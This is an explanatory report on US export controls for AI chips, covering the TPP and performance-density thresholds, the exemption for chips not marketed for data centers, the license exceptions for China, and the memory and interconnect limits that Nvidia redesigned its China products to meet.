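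With margins this small, a chip's classification depends on the manufacturer's published specifications. Raising the clock speed of an RTX 4090 D by 2% would push its actual performance above the limit, but its official score would not change. The practical difference between a controlled RTX 4090 and an uncontrolled RTX 4090 D is also small, since nine RTX 4090s do about as much arithmetic as ten RTX 4090 Ds.

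Without the exemption for gaming products, BIS's density test would control even mid-range gaming cards. All four gaming cards in the table have densities above 5.92, so both D cards would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia sold them for data centers. So would the RTX 5070, a much lower-end card that launched at $549. It scores 1,976 on a die of 263 square millimeters, for a density of 7.5. That is higher than the density of the A100, which cost many times as much, because the RTX 5070 is made with a newer process that fits more circuits into each square millimeter.

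### How well TPP measures usefulness

TPP measures what a chip could do if every circuit were busy all the time, which no real workload achieves. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, it got 38% to 43% of their peak rate. The fraction of peak performance a chip reaches depends heavily on memory, interconnect and software, so two chips with equal TPP can perform quite differently in practice.

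TPP does not account for memory speed. For example, the H100 and its successor, the H200, have the same processor and the same TPP, but the H200's memory transfers 4,800 GB per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. For a model with 16 GB of weights, this limits a single user to about 300 tokens a second on the H200 and 209 on the H100.

TPP overstates how well gaming cards perform in training. An RTX 4090 has a third of the H100's TPP, but training usually needs running totals in 32 bits. In that mode, the card's 16-bit speed is about 165 teraFLOPS, a sixth of the H100's 989. The card also lacks the H100's fast links, so it would probably reach a smaller share of its peak in a large cluster.

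Low-precision arithmetic narrows the gap between the RTX 5090 and the H100. The RTX 5090 can calculate with 4-bit floating-point numbers, while the H100's tensor cores go no lower than 8 bits. The RTX 5090's TPP is 42% of the H100's, but at each chip's lowest precision it performs 1,676 trillion operations a second against the H100's 1,979 trillion, or 85% as many. If a model answers nearly as well with 4-bit weights as with 8-bit ones, as Nvidia reports for its own format, the 85% figure is closer to what a user gets, at least where memory is not the bottleneck. Each time engineers learn to use shorter numbers without losing accuracy, a chip with a given TPP can do more useful work.

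Benchmarks of real performance depend on software, so a manufacturer could submit a chip with slow drivers and release faster ones after the ruling. The processing performance score is crude, but a company can lower it honestly only by giving up some computing capacity, and a customs officer or a rival can check the calculation.

BIS also uses TPP to measure quantities of chips. License applicants must add up the TPP of every integrated circuit they want to ship and report the total. According to Morrison Foerster, the new control on remote access applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million. That is the combined TPP of about 758 H100s.

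### A fixed limit in a growing market

The limit has stayed at 4,800 since October 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that dense 16-bit performance grew 62% a year across 102 Nvidia data center GPUs. At that rate, a chip that scores half the limit today would have a successor above the limit in about 17 months. No GPU in their data released before 2019 meets the 2022 or 2025 criteria, but most of those released since 2020 do.

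Other estimates of the pace differ widely. The research group Epoch AI found growth of 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, which would make the doubling time 27 months instead of 17. Epoch covered 170 devices from many makers and treated tensor cores separately from general ones. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, implies growth of 138% a year. That figure comes from comparing 16-bit rates on old chips with 4-bit rates on new ones, and Del Sozzo and colleagues object that bit lengths cannot keep shrinking. Their own figure is the most relevant to Nvidia's data center line. They found slower growth at higher precisions. 32-bit performance doubled every 1.67 years, and 64-bit performance, which matters more to scientists than to AI companies, took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double.

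Gaming cards' scores have also risen, though more slowly. Nvidia's top gaming card scored about 2,270 in 2020 (the RTX 3090), 5,284 in 2022 and 6,704 in 2025. The next model down went from 3,120 (RTX 4080) to 3,602 (RTX 5080), and two more increases of the same percentage would bring it to about 4,800. A limit of 4,800 would then cover Nvidia's top two gaming cards, though it would have covered none in 2020.

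If BIS wants to keep a rival at the level of 2020, the threshold should stay where it is, and the widening gap between that level and the best American hardware is intended. But a fixed threshold also covers more ordinary products every few years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured that distance in TPP and calculated ratios of 23.6 before the H200 decision and 3.54 after it. The ratio had also been 3.54 under the 2022 rule, because the best chip Nvidia could sell to China under that rule, the H800, had the same TPP as the H200. Measured by TPP alone, the H200 decision undid the 2023 tightening.

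The ratios depend partly on the choice of precision. Most chips run twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, but the B300, the top American chip in the study, runs three times as fast, which raises its TPP. At 8 bits, which all these chips support, the ratios would be roughly 16 and 2.4. The ratios are also smaller when adjusted for price. The B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200.

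These figures all hold only if the controls work and nobody outside their reach sells a comparable chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such a gap can last, and cite Britain's failed attempt to keep its textile machinery in the country during the industrial revolution. For now, though, China has trouble making enough chips. The paper also cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027.

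### Earlier scores and how they rose

In the 1990s, the United States and its allies rated whole computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, this measure took account of bit length, but it weighted each operation by 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96), so a 64-bit operation counted as 1 and a 32-bit operation as two thirds. A machine that doubled its rate by halving its precision therefore got a higher score, whereas its TPP would stay the same.

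In 1996 a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia could get an American computer rated up to 7,000 without an individual license. The US government raised that limit to 12,300, 20,000, 28,000 and 85,000, and in 2002 to 190,000, as widely sold computers reached each one. In 1999 Apple advertised the Power Mac G4 as a desktop computer that the government classed as a supercomputer. The following year Japan restricted exports of Sony's PlayStation 2 game console, reportedly because its image processing could help guide missiles.

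In 2006 the United States moved to adjusted peak performance. This measure takes each processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations, multiplies it by 0.9 for vector processors (which work on long rows of numbers at once) or 0.3 for others, and adds up the results. The limit for computers began at 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS and had reached 29 by 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70, the latest increase.

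Adjusted peak performance is nearly useless for AI hardware because it excludes calculations below 64-bit precision. An RTX 4090 rates at most about 1.2, so a machine would need about 60 of them to pass the limit. Even an H100 rates at most about 60, which is below the limit. BIS needed a new measure in 2022 because the old one did not cover the chip it most wanted to control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has kept 4,800 as the TPP threshold in its definition of a controlled chip, whereas its predecessors raised the older limits. But its January 2026 policy for China allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 if they also meet a limit on memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, one of the two chips that the policy names as examples, scores about 20,900. BIS will now consider allowing sales to China of chips that score more than four times the 4,800 threshold.

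### Other countries' lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on a common list of sensitive goods, still relies on adjusted peak performance in its entry for computers and does not use TPP or performance density. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan take their computer entries from that list, so those entries use the older measure too. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the group is very unlikely to adopt the American limits.

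Members can add their own controls, as the EU did in September 2025 for items including quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. But a distributor in Munich who wants to send an H100 to Shenzhen still has to calculate its TPP, because the American rules on reexports and foreign-made chips apply to the sale.

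## The "designed or marketed for data centers" test

Nvidia's RTX 5070 has a higher performance density than the A100, yet shops in China can sell it because of a note to entry 3A090. The note removes a chip from the entry if it is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. This clause is the main way US law separates consumer hardware from AI hardware.

BIS added the note in October 2023, when it stopped limiting its controls to chips with fast links to other chips. Gaming cards lack such links, so the old limit had exempted them. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had earlier told The Economist that the US government might regulate computing power alone because that would be simpler. The magazine warned that such a rule could catch the graphics processors used in video games, a market it put at $40 billion a year.

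Lawyers often call the note a consumer exemption, as in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The name describes the note's main effect, but the note does not mention consumers, and a chip for a car or a hospital scanner can also qualify.

### What the note means for a sale to China

The result depends on the chip's market and its score:

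- Data center chips get no benefit from the note, so the density tests apply to them from a TPP of 1,600. A chip that falls under 3A090.a needs an individual license. A weaker one that falls only under 3A090.b may qualify for a license exception.
- Chips for other markets that score below 4,800 are outside 3A090. This group includes most gaming cards, such as the RTX 5080. These chips usually fall under 3A991.p, an entry with much lighter controls, and need a license mainly for embargoed countries and restricted customers.
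- Chips for other markets that score 4,800 or more stay in 3A090.a. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are in this group. They may qualify for a license exception.

The exception for China is called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). It also covers the other countries in group D:5, Macau, and companies headquartered in any of these places. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out the procedure:

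1. The exporter obtains a written purchase order before shipping.
2. At least 25 days before the first shipment, it sends BIS a notice with the chip's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designs and markets it.
3. BIS reviews the notice. By the twenty-fifth day, its online system either confirms that the exporter can use NAC or tells it to apply for a license.

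NAC is more like a fast license than a notification, because BIS can refuse. A government shutdown pauses the 25-day period. One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to a stated quantity and value. That suits an animation studio ordering 200 cards better than a wholesaler whose cards will end up with thousands of gamers.

*Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*, an exporter notice, describes how BIS split off a second exception in April 2024, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), which requires no notice. ACA originally covered countries in groups D:1 and D:4 that were not also in D:5. It also covers transfers within China, so a Chinese company that has lawfully imported an RTX 5090 can sell it to another Chinese company without telling BIS, unless a separate restriction applies to the buyer or the intended use.

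### Whether the RTX 5090 can use the exception

In principle, the card can be exported under NAC because Nvidia sells it for gaming, but BIS's approval is much less certain. In January 2025 BIS listed what officials consider when reviewing a NAC notice. They check whether the chip scores above 2,800 or has more than 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, whether the buyer has military or intelligence ties, and whether the chips will go into a cluster or a standalone machine such as a workstation. For a cluster, they also consider its size and whether only a company from the United States or a partner country will use it.

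Officials cannot use the 2,800 figure to choose between gaming cards, because a gaming card needs NAC only if it scores at least 4,800. The RTX 5090 also exceeds the bandwidth figure, with 1,792 GB/s. Its chances of approval would depend mostly on the buyer, since an order for twenty workstations is easier to defend than one for a server room.

Nvidia did not use the NAC exception when it launched the card in January 2025, and instead offered Chinese buyers the slower RTX 5090 D. Outsiders cannot tell whether BIS has ever confirmed a notice for the full card, because the law generally requires the agency to keep such filings confidential. The exception is unavailable where the rules on end uses and end users require a license, and BIS can impose that requirement on a particular company by private letter.

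An exporter could apply for an individual license instead. The RTX 5090 is far below the TPP and memory bandwidth limits for case-by-case review under the January 2026 policy. The law firm Pillsbury gives the bandwidth limit as 6,500 GB/s. But the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the conditions with large AI customers in mind. They include proof that the recipient has sufficient security procedures, which a chain of computer shops would find hard to provide.

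Both exceptions were still in BIS's regulations (*15 CFR Part 740*) in August 2026. They predate the AI Diffusion Rule, so the repeal of that rule in November does not in itself abolish them. But the repeal may have undone the rule's changes to them, including the longer NAC questionnaire and the extension of ACA to every country outside group D:5 and Macau.

The scope of ACA matters to gamers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where advanced chips have required a license since November 19. If ACA still applies worldwide, a distributor can send RTX 5090s to a shop in Singapore without applying for a license. If ACA has returned to its 2024 scope and BIS has not added these countries, the distributor needs a license unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

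### The same die in a gaming card and a server card

Two Nvidia products from 2023 show how much this test depends on the market a product is sold to. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card that launched at $799, and the L4, a small server card, both use the AD104 chip, which has an area of 294.5 square millimeters. Nvidia advertises 641 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the gaming card and 485 trillion for the L4. Both figures assume sparsity, so the table halves them.

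| | RTX 4070 Ti | L4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense rate at 8 bits (trillions per second) | 320.5 | 242.5 |
| TPP | 2,564 | 1,940 |
| Performance density | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Memory | 12 GB, 504 GB/s | 24 GB, 300 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 285 watts | 72 watts |
| Cooling | Fans on the card | Airflow from the server |
| Sale to China | Outside 3A090 | Individual license under 3A090.a |

The L4 exceeds 1,600 in TPP and 5.92 in performance density, so as a data center chip it falls under 3A090.a and cannot use NAC. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, has a TPP about a third higher and a higher performance density, but the note excludes it from the entry. Any minimum TPP or performance density low enough to cover the L4 would also cover the RTX 4070 Ti, so BIS could not have controlled only the L4 with the two measures it uses for everything else.

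The L4's market reflects real differences in the hardware. It has twice the memory and does about three times as much arithmetic per watt, which matters a great deal to a company running thousands of cards. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory or energy efficiency, and the data center label is a rough substitute for measuring them.

Nvidia later used this die in a third product, the L2, a server card for China. At 193 trillion operations a second, the L2 scores 1,544, just below the point where the density test begins. The AD104 is therefore controlled in the L4, exempt in the gaming card because of its market, and exempt in the L2 because of its score.

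### Evidence of design and marketing

The regulation on NAC calls for a data sheet or similar document but has no checklist for deciding what a chip is for. A chip meets the test if it is either designed or marketed for data centers. A server chip therefore meets it even if its maker calls it a gaming product, and so does a gaming chip that its maker advertises to data centers.

Data sheets are the easiest evidence to find, but they are also the easiest to rewrite. Physical features are more reliable because changing them costs money. A card with no fan, like the L4, would overheat in an ordinary home computer, so passive cooling is strong evidence that a card was designed for servers. A fan is weaker evidence that a card was designed for consumers, because some cards have a blower that pushes hot air out of the back of the case, which lets a builder pack several of them into one machine.

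Size also helps distinguish gaming cards from data center chips. Many high-end gaming cards take up three or more slots and fit badly in a standard server, although workshops can replace the cooler. Contracts are weaker evidence. Nvidia's driver license forbids most data center use of its gaming cards, which supports its claim that it does not market them for data centers but does not change what the hardware can do.

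Sales records may be better evidence of marketing than brochures. If a company sold 10,000 "gaming" cards directly to a cloud provider and helped install them, BIS would have a good argument that it was marketing them for data centers. The test is harder to apply when a reseller advertises the cards. A dealer in Shenzhen, for example, might fit RTX 4090s with blowers and offer them as server cards. The note does not specify whose design or marketing counts, so BIS could argue that the rebuilt card is a new data center product. The original maker's classification would presumably stay the same.

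### Workstation cards and desktop AI computers

A workstation is a powerful desktop computer for work such as engineering or film effects. Its graphics cards often have more memory than gaming cards and sometimes use the same chip as server cards. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which uses the same GB202 die as the RTX 5090, comes in three editions, all with 96 GB of memory. The Server Edition relies on the server's fans, while the Workstation Edition has its own. The Max-Q Workstation Edition uses less power and has a blower, so up to four fit in one machine.

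All three score well above 4,800, so they fall under 3A090.a. Only the two workstation editions could qualify for NAC. The Max-Q version is harder to classify because the features that let four cards fit in one workstation also make it convenient in a server rack. A reviewer could reasonably want to know who was buying it.

The label has a larger effect on workstation cards below the ceiling. In January 2024 Nvidia introduced the RTX 5880 Ada, which it sold in China. Its advertised rate of 1,108.4 trillion operations a second gives a TPP of about 4,434. The card's density is about 7.3, so it would need an individual license for China if Nvidia sold it for servers. As a workstation card, it needs neither a license nor a notice under 3A090.

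Desktop AI computers are a less obvious case because their makers sell them for AI. Nvidia's DGX Spark is a small box with 128 GB of memory for developers who want to run or adjust models at their desks. Nvidia advertises one petaFLOP (a thousand teraFLOPS) at 4 bits with sparsity, which gives a TPP of 2,000. The note's test is whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centers, not for AI, so a computer sold for AI can still contain an exempt chip.

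The DGX Spark's size, price and intended place on a desk make the exemption the more natural reading, but some evidence suggests it is a data center product. It shares the "DGX" name with Nvidia's data center systems, runs related software, and has a fast network port that lets users join two of them. If BIS treated its chip as a data center product, the chip would fall under 3A090 unless it had more than 625 square millimeters of countable silicon.

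The larger DGX Station contains a Blackwell Ultra, a chip that Nvidia designed for data centers and that scores about 60,000. An exporter might argue that the "item" is a desktop computer and can use NAC. Accepting that argument would let a maker avoid the strictest controls by putting a data center chip in a different case, so BIS would very likely apply the test to the chip. Even if BIS accepted the argument, it could still refuse the notice.

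### Server processors

Ordinary server central processors (CPUs) pose the opposite problem, because they are plainly data center products but BIS probably did not have them in mind. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that some server CPUs had already exceeded the limits. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon processors appeared to be eligible for NAC, which requires a notice for exports to China. Tesla's D1 chip and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy might need a full license.

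CPUs are reaching the limits because designers have been adding circuits for matrix arithmetic. Moving data between a CPU and a separate AI chip takes time, and writing software for both is harder than writing it for one. CSET reports that Alibaba Cloud advertised Intel's Xeons for running AI models and that Naver, a South Korean company, replaced Nvidia GPUs with them for some applications. CSET knew of these CPUs being used mainly for inference, not training.

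Makers rarely publish a TPP or the rate needed to calculate it for a CPU. CSET's method is:

TPP = operations per core per clock cycle × number of cores × clock speed × bit length

Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each of which can do 2,048 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers. All the cores can run together at a boosted speed of 2.9 gigahertz (billion cycles a second), which gives 380 trillion operations a second and a TPP of about 3,040. At the guaranteed base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, the TPP is about 1,990. With roughly 1,530 square millimeters of silicon, the density is 2.0 at the boosted speed and 1.3 at the base speed. The processor falls under 3A090.b only at the boosted speed.

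CSET used the boosted speed where it could find one, and BIS's instruction to use the theoretical maximum supports that choice. CSET still wanted clearer guidance because BIS had not explained how to apply the formula to CPUs. There is less doubt about whether newer processors are controlled. Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, for example, scores about 6,700 by the same method, which would bring it within 3A090.a.

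The market test works badly for server CPUs because nearly all of them are for data centers, including those that mainly run websites and databases. Exempting them would help Chinese companies run AI models, and could free their scarce AI chips for training. Keeping the controls would cost Intel sales in China, which supplied 27% of its revenue in 2023, and could push buyers toward Chinese designers such as Loongson. CSET also expected American companies to sell versions with the matrix circuits turned off. These could still run websites and databases, so this outcome may do the least harm to both sides.

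Tesla's D1 chip shows why the test includes design as well as marketing. Tesla developed the chip for its own AI computers and did not market it to other companies, so a test based only on marketing would have missed it.

### Objections to the test and the case for keeping it

A maker that classifies its own chip also writes the description that decides this test. A false description is easier to hide in the AI chip market than in most industries because a few large companies buy much of the supply. A maker could sell to them in private meetings and leave data centers out of its public brochures.

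A company's intent can also be hard to prove. Marketing leaves emails, presentations and invoices, but design intent is harder to show when engineers planned one die for several markets from the start, as Nvidia presumably did with the AD104. BIS has to prove that the product was designed or marketed for data centers even to impose a civil penalty.

Buyers have no reason to respect the label. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites news reports of Chinese workshops rebuilding gaming cards for AI work. The test's most serious weakness is that buyers can put even honestly labeled cards in a data center without the maker's knowledge.

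Even so, IAPS recommends keeping the distinction for now, because chip designers could get around every technical definition it knows of. The AD104 supports that view for definitions based on processing performance. Limits on memory or chip-to-chip links might separate the products better, but makers can redesign those features too.

The 4,800 ceiling also limits the damage from a misleading label, which can exempt a chip that scores 4,700 but not one that scores 15,832. The market test is therefore never the only control on the most powerful hardware. The ceiling is the part of the rule that gamers and chipmakers object to.

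After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule covered basic American products and that foreign companies, including Chinese ones, would take the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it wanted its controls to be as focused as possible. In January 2025 Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, complained that the AI Diffusion Rule would control technology already common in mainstream gaming PCs.

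The rule did reach gaming hardware, as Finkle said, but the practical burden was smaller than the complaint suggests. Most gaming cards scored below 4,800 and were exempt. For cards above that score, the same rule extended ACA worldwide, so a seller could have sent an RTX 4090 to France with a purchase order and no application. The complaint is stronger for China, where buyers of the top cards depend on BIS's approval.

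### Other legal ways to identify consumer goods

Export law already has a consumer test for encryption, the scrambling of data to keep it private. Products with strong encryption face special controls, but these are much lighter for "mass market" products. To count as mass market, a product must be on sale to the public from stock, without restriction, in shops, online, or by mail or telephone. Buyers must be able to install it without much help from the supplier, and they must not be able to change the encryption easily. They must also be able to find out the price and main features without consulting the seller.

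This test relies on facts that an official can check online. An RTX 4070 Ti would easily meet the sales conditions. An H100 probably would not, since Nvidia publishes no price for it and most buyers get it inside a server. The result for an L4 is less clear because online dealers sell single cards. A maker could exempt a server card from the controls by selling it in shops.

Retail sale is also a better reason to relax controls on encryption than on chips. Once anyone can buy a program and copy it, a license requirement achieves little. But every additional graphics card must be manufactured, and a thousand cards are far more useful for AI than one. BIS has not allowed the encryption test to override the chip controls. In 2023 it added paragraphs to nine other entries for products that meet the 3A090 or 4A090 limits, so a gaming PC with mass-market encryption remains controlled if its graphics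 chip meets those limits.

Another possible model is the term "specially designed", which appears throughout the control list. BIS adopted its present definition in 2013 to reduce arguments about what a designer had intended. The definition covers any item whose development gave it the properties that bring it under an entry, along with parts for use in a listed item. It then excludes certain parts and components, including those that the maker developed for both listed and unlisted products. The maker needs documents from the time of development to prove that it developed a part or component for both.

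That release would favor the industry if it applied to chips. Nvidia could show that it had developed the AD104 for both gaming and server cards, and the L4 might then escape control along with the RTX 4070 Ti. The data center note avoids this result because marketing a product for data centers is enough to bring it under control, regardless of what its die was developed for.

The United States took another approach in January 2026, when it put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. The tariff exempts chips for consumer uses outside data centers, and also chips for American data centers, research and several other domestic purposes. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the tariff as a parallel step to the new export policy. It lets the government collect a share of the H200 sales to China,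 because those chips have to enter the United States for testing first.

The exemption depends on what happens to the chip after import, so the same chip can be taxable in one shipment and exempt in another. Its maker's advertising does not determine whether it is exempt. For now this hardly affects gamers, since the tariff covers performance ranges around the H200 and AMD's MI325X that no gaming card reaches.

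A test based on how a chip is used avoids the problem of buyers ignoring labels, but someone has to check the use. American customs officers can demand records from an importer in Texas and collect the unpaid tariff if its claim about the use was false. BIS has much less power over the tenth owner of a graphics card in Shenzhen, so a test based on the product is easier to apply there, even though it reveals little about what the owner will do.

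## Memory and interconnect limits, and chips redesigned to fit the rules

Nvidia's H20, a data center chip designed for China, has 15% of the H100's processing performance. It can still generate text for a single user faster than the H100 because it has faster memory, which TPP does not measure. Since 2022, BIS has limited interconnect, then arithmetic alone, then memory, and each time Nvidia has redesigned its products for China to fit the limits.

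### What slows a chip down

When a language model processes a prompt (prefill), the chip works on all the prompt's tokens together, so each weight it reads from memory is used in many calculations. When the model generates text (decode), the chip works on one token at a time and has to read the weights again for each one. Those weights take up 10 to 100 GB, according to *WaferLLM* (2025), a paper on running language models on very large chips, while a GPU can hold only about 100 MB on the processor itself. Adding GPUs lets a company serve more people at once, but it does not shorten the wait for each answer.

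A model with eight billion 16-bit weights illustrates how the ranking of the H20 and H100 can reverse. For each token, the chip must read 16 GB and perform about 16 billion operations.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Dense FP16 rate | 148 teraFLOPS | 989 teraFLOPS |
| Most tokens per second for one user (memory limit) | 250 | 209 |
| Most tokens per second for all users (arithmetic limit) | 9,250 | about 61,800 |
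| Users at which arithmetic becomes the limit | 37 | 295 |

One reading of the weights serves every user, so total output grows with the number of users until the tensor cores are fully used. On these figures, the H20 produces more than the H100 up to about 44 users, and beyond that the H100 produces more, by a growing margin. Real systems must also read each user's earlier text separately, so memory remains the bottleneck up to a larger number of users than the table suggests. The H100 processes prompts almost seven times as fast as the H20.

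*The H20 Problem*, a report by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), says the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The H20's memory bandwidth is higher by the same proportion, which explains the figure. The claim is fair for generating text for a few users at a time, but it does not hold for long prompts or many users at once.

Training depends more on interconnect. Suppose eight chips each train a copy of the same eight-billion-weight model on different examples and must combine their 16-bit corrections after every step. With a common method, each chip sends about 28 GB. NVLink on the H100 carries a combined 900 GB/s, or 450 in each direction, so the exchange takes about 62 milliseconds. It takes 140 milliseconds over links with a combined 400 GB/s, and about 440 through the PCIe slot of an RTX 5090. Software can hide some of this delay by sending some corrections while the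 chip is still calculating others.

### The 600 GB/s limit, the A800 and the H800

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions and excluding memory. The A100's NVLink ran at exactly 600 GB/s. An RTX 4090, which connects only through PCIe at 64 GB/s, was far below the threshold.

A chip was controlled only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers the two products that followed. The A800 was an A100 with its chip-to-chip links cut to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Both kept the AI computing speed and memory of the originals, so buyers whose models fit on one chip lost no performance.

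Buyers who trained large models lost some computing capacity, but the loss was much smaller than the 56% cut in link speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, or 15%, to manage communication between chips, according to an issue brief by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). Some of those units' work was handling traffic between servers, which DeepSeek would also have had with H100s.

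BIS dropped the interconnect condition in October 2023 and relied on TPP and performance density instead. CSIS reads the change as an admission that large numbers of weaker chips can provide a great deal of computing power. CSET's *BIS 2023 Update Explainer* notes that the controls have counted chips on the same circuit board together since October 2022, so mounting several weaker chips on one board has never avoided the limits.

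### The H20

The 2023 rule brought the A800 and H800 under control but left memory and interconnect unrestricted. Nvidia therefore reversed its 2022 approach, cutting the H20's arithmetic performance while keeping the H100's 900 GB/s links. It also gave the chip 96 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the standard H100.

PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia* reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers in December 2023 against redesigning chips to get around a limit. If a redesigned chip still enabled AI work in China, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The H20 went on sale in early 2024, but BIS did not restrict it until April 2025.

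Meanwhile, text generation had become more important because developers were training models to work through problems in long chains of text, and training them on text that other models had written. IFP argued that inference had become central to improving models as well as running them, and urged BIS to block the H20 and extend its controls to inference chips.

### The April 2025 letters and the RTX 5090 D

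BIS imposed a new license requirement by private letter. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered shipments to China of the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell.

Nvidia's announcement gave no numbers. According to the Financial Times, Intel, which had received similar instructions, told its Chinese customers that a chip would need a license if it had at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s of both combined. These limits do not appear in entry 3A090.

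| GB/s | Memory | Input and output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported limit | 1,400 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,792 | 128 | 1,920 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 1,344 | 128 | 1,472 |

The RTX 5090 D was a gaming card that Nvidia had already slowed to get below 4,800 TPP. It kept the full memory of the RTX 5090, so it exceeded two of the new limits, and Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop supplying it to China. In August 2025 Nvidia introduced the RTX 5090 D V2, which has the same processor but 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB, and 25% less memory bandwidth. The lower bandwidth reduces the maximum speed for one user of the eight-billion-weight model from 112 tokens a second to 84.

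The V2 is 4% below the reported memory bandwidth limit. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000D, a workstation card for China from the same period, is even closer, at 1,398 GB/s according to Reuters. BIS had not published the limits, but anyone who read the cards' data sheets could have guessed the one on memory bandwidth.

By then Chinese officials were also limiting these sales. After Washington agreed in the summer of 2025 to license the H20 again, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it, and in September it reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering the RTX PRO 6000D. In 2026 the hardware news site Wccftech reported that China was blocking imports of the RTX 5090 D V2. Colorful, a Chinese company that builds cards around Nvidia's chips, denied this in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026), saying that China had made no such decision and that the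 company was still making and selling the card. But Colorful has an interest in reassuring buyers and could have been using chips it already had, so its denial does not settle whether new chips were getting through customs.

Beijing has since softened its position on at least one product. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that cards that complied with the American rules were running short in China by November. Chinese technology companies evidently want these cards for more than graphics.

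### The January 2026 rule

The January 2026 policy added a memory limit to a published chip rule. An exporter can get case-by-case review for a sale to China or Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and HBM and GDDR are types of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security names both in its definition, so the limit still applies if a maker switches from one to the other.

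| | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 GB/s | |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Within both |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 × 8 = 20,920 | 6,000 GB/s | Within both |
| Half a Blackwell Ultra | 7,500 × 4 = 30,000 | 4,000 GB/s | Over on TPP |
| Blackwell Ultra | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Over on both |

The H200 is well below both limits, while the MI325X is within 0.4% of the TPP limit and 8% of the memory limit. Officials probably chose the chips first and the limits afterward. The hypothetical half-size Blackwell Ultra shows why a memory limit alone would not have been enough, because a newer chip can have less memory bandwidth than the H200 but nearly twice its TPP.

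This rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth, which was the focus of the first rule. The applicant has to report the figure, and an American laboratory has to confirm it along with TPP, memory bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package. The H200 can therefore go to China with the full 900 GB/s links that BIS would not allow on an H100 in 2022.

The definition of memory bandwidth counts only DRAM, but some AI chips keep a model's weights in SRAM, a faster memory on the processor itself. The chip designer Groq uses no HBM and gets about 80,000 GB/s from a few hundred megabytes of SRAM, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs. None of that bandwidth counts toward the limit, although it is twelve times as high. However, a large model needs a great many of these chips. BIS also leaves out memory that a chip reaches through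 its interconnect if the interconnect figure already includes it, to avoid counting the same traffic twice. In principle, a designer could put some of the memory behind a link to lower the memory bandwidth figure, the only bandwidth figure with a cap, although officials reviewing the application would see the interconnect figure too.

The cap on sales to China, at half of American shipments, applies to each product separately, so it also discourages chips made only for China. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so its cap would be close to zero. An application for H20s would probably face a presumption of denial, even though the H200 does the same arithmetic more than six times as fast. BIS also described the policy as covering chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, and applicants have to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. Redesign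 remains worthwhile only for products that need no license, such as the RTX 5090 D V2.

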